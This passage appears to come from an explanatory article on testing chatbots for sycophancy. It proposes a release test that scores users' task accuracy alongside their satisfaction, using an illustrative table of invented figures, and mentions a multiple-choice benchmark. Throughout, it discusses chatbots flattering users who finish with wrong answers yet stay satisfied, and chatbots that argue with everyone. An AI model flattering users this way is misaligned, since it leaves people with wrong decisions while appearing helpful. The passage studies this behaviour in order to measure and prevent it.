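Naveed and Fain came close to running the kind of test a company would need, but they measured approval and writing quality in different people. A release test should measure approval and task results in the same users.

For example, a company could ask 2,000 people to look at a small shop's figures and decide whether a price cut would raise its profit. It would choose the figures so that about half of people get the answer wrong at first. Each person would write down a decision, discuss it with either the current chatbot or the proposed replacement, and decide again. They would then rate their satisfaction and, only after that, say whether the chatbot had agreed with them too much. The results might look like this (all the figures are invented):

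| Result | Current chatbot (1,000 users) | Replacement (1,000 users) |
|---|---|---|
| Started wrong, finished right | 150 of 500 | 275 of 500 |
| Started right, finished right | 450 of 500 | 440 of 500 |
| Finished right overall | 60% | 71.5% |
| Satisfied | 82% | 76% |
| Finished wrong but satisfied | 328 | 205 |
| Said the chatbot agreed too much | 12% | 9% |

Of the 400 people who finished with the wrong answer, 328 (82 per cent) were satisfied with the current chatbot, the same share as among people who finished with the right answer. Their satisfaction therefore doesn't show whether the chatbot helped them, but if the company looked only at satisfaction, it would keep this chatbot.

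The company should set its rules before it sees the results. It might require the replacement to raise the share of right answers by at least 5 points and lower satisfaction by no more than 10, since people who leave for a more flattering chatbot gain nothing from the change. The replacement meets both requirements. It raises the share of right answers by 11.5 points (95 per cent interval 7.4 to 15.6) and lowers satisfaction by 6 points (interval 2.4 to 9.6).

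A third rule would guard against a chatbot that argues with everybody. Among people who started with the right answer, the share who kept it should not fall by more than 5 points. It fell by 2 points, but with only 500 people in each group, the interval runs from a fall of 5.9 points to a rise of 1.9, so the company can't yet rule out a fall of more than 5 points. If it doubled the number of people and the percentages stayed the same, the largest plausible fall would be 4.7 points, and the replacement would pass.

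The test should also check whether the chatbot accepts good evidence. Some participants could receive a supplier's letter showing that the chatbot assumed the wrong costs, and others an irrelevant letter. A cheaper automated test could come first. *SycoBench-600*, a set of 600 multiple-choice questions, measures whether a model accepts correct suggestions as well as whether it resists wrong ones, so a model that rejects every suggestion can't get full marks.

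None of this would catch harm that builds up over weeks. Detecting that would require a longer study of people using the chatbot for their own problems. The company should also test the finished app with its hidden instructions and memory switched on, because the apps that Klem and Peters tested were usually more sycophantic than the same companies' models without these additions.
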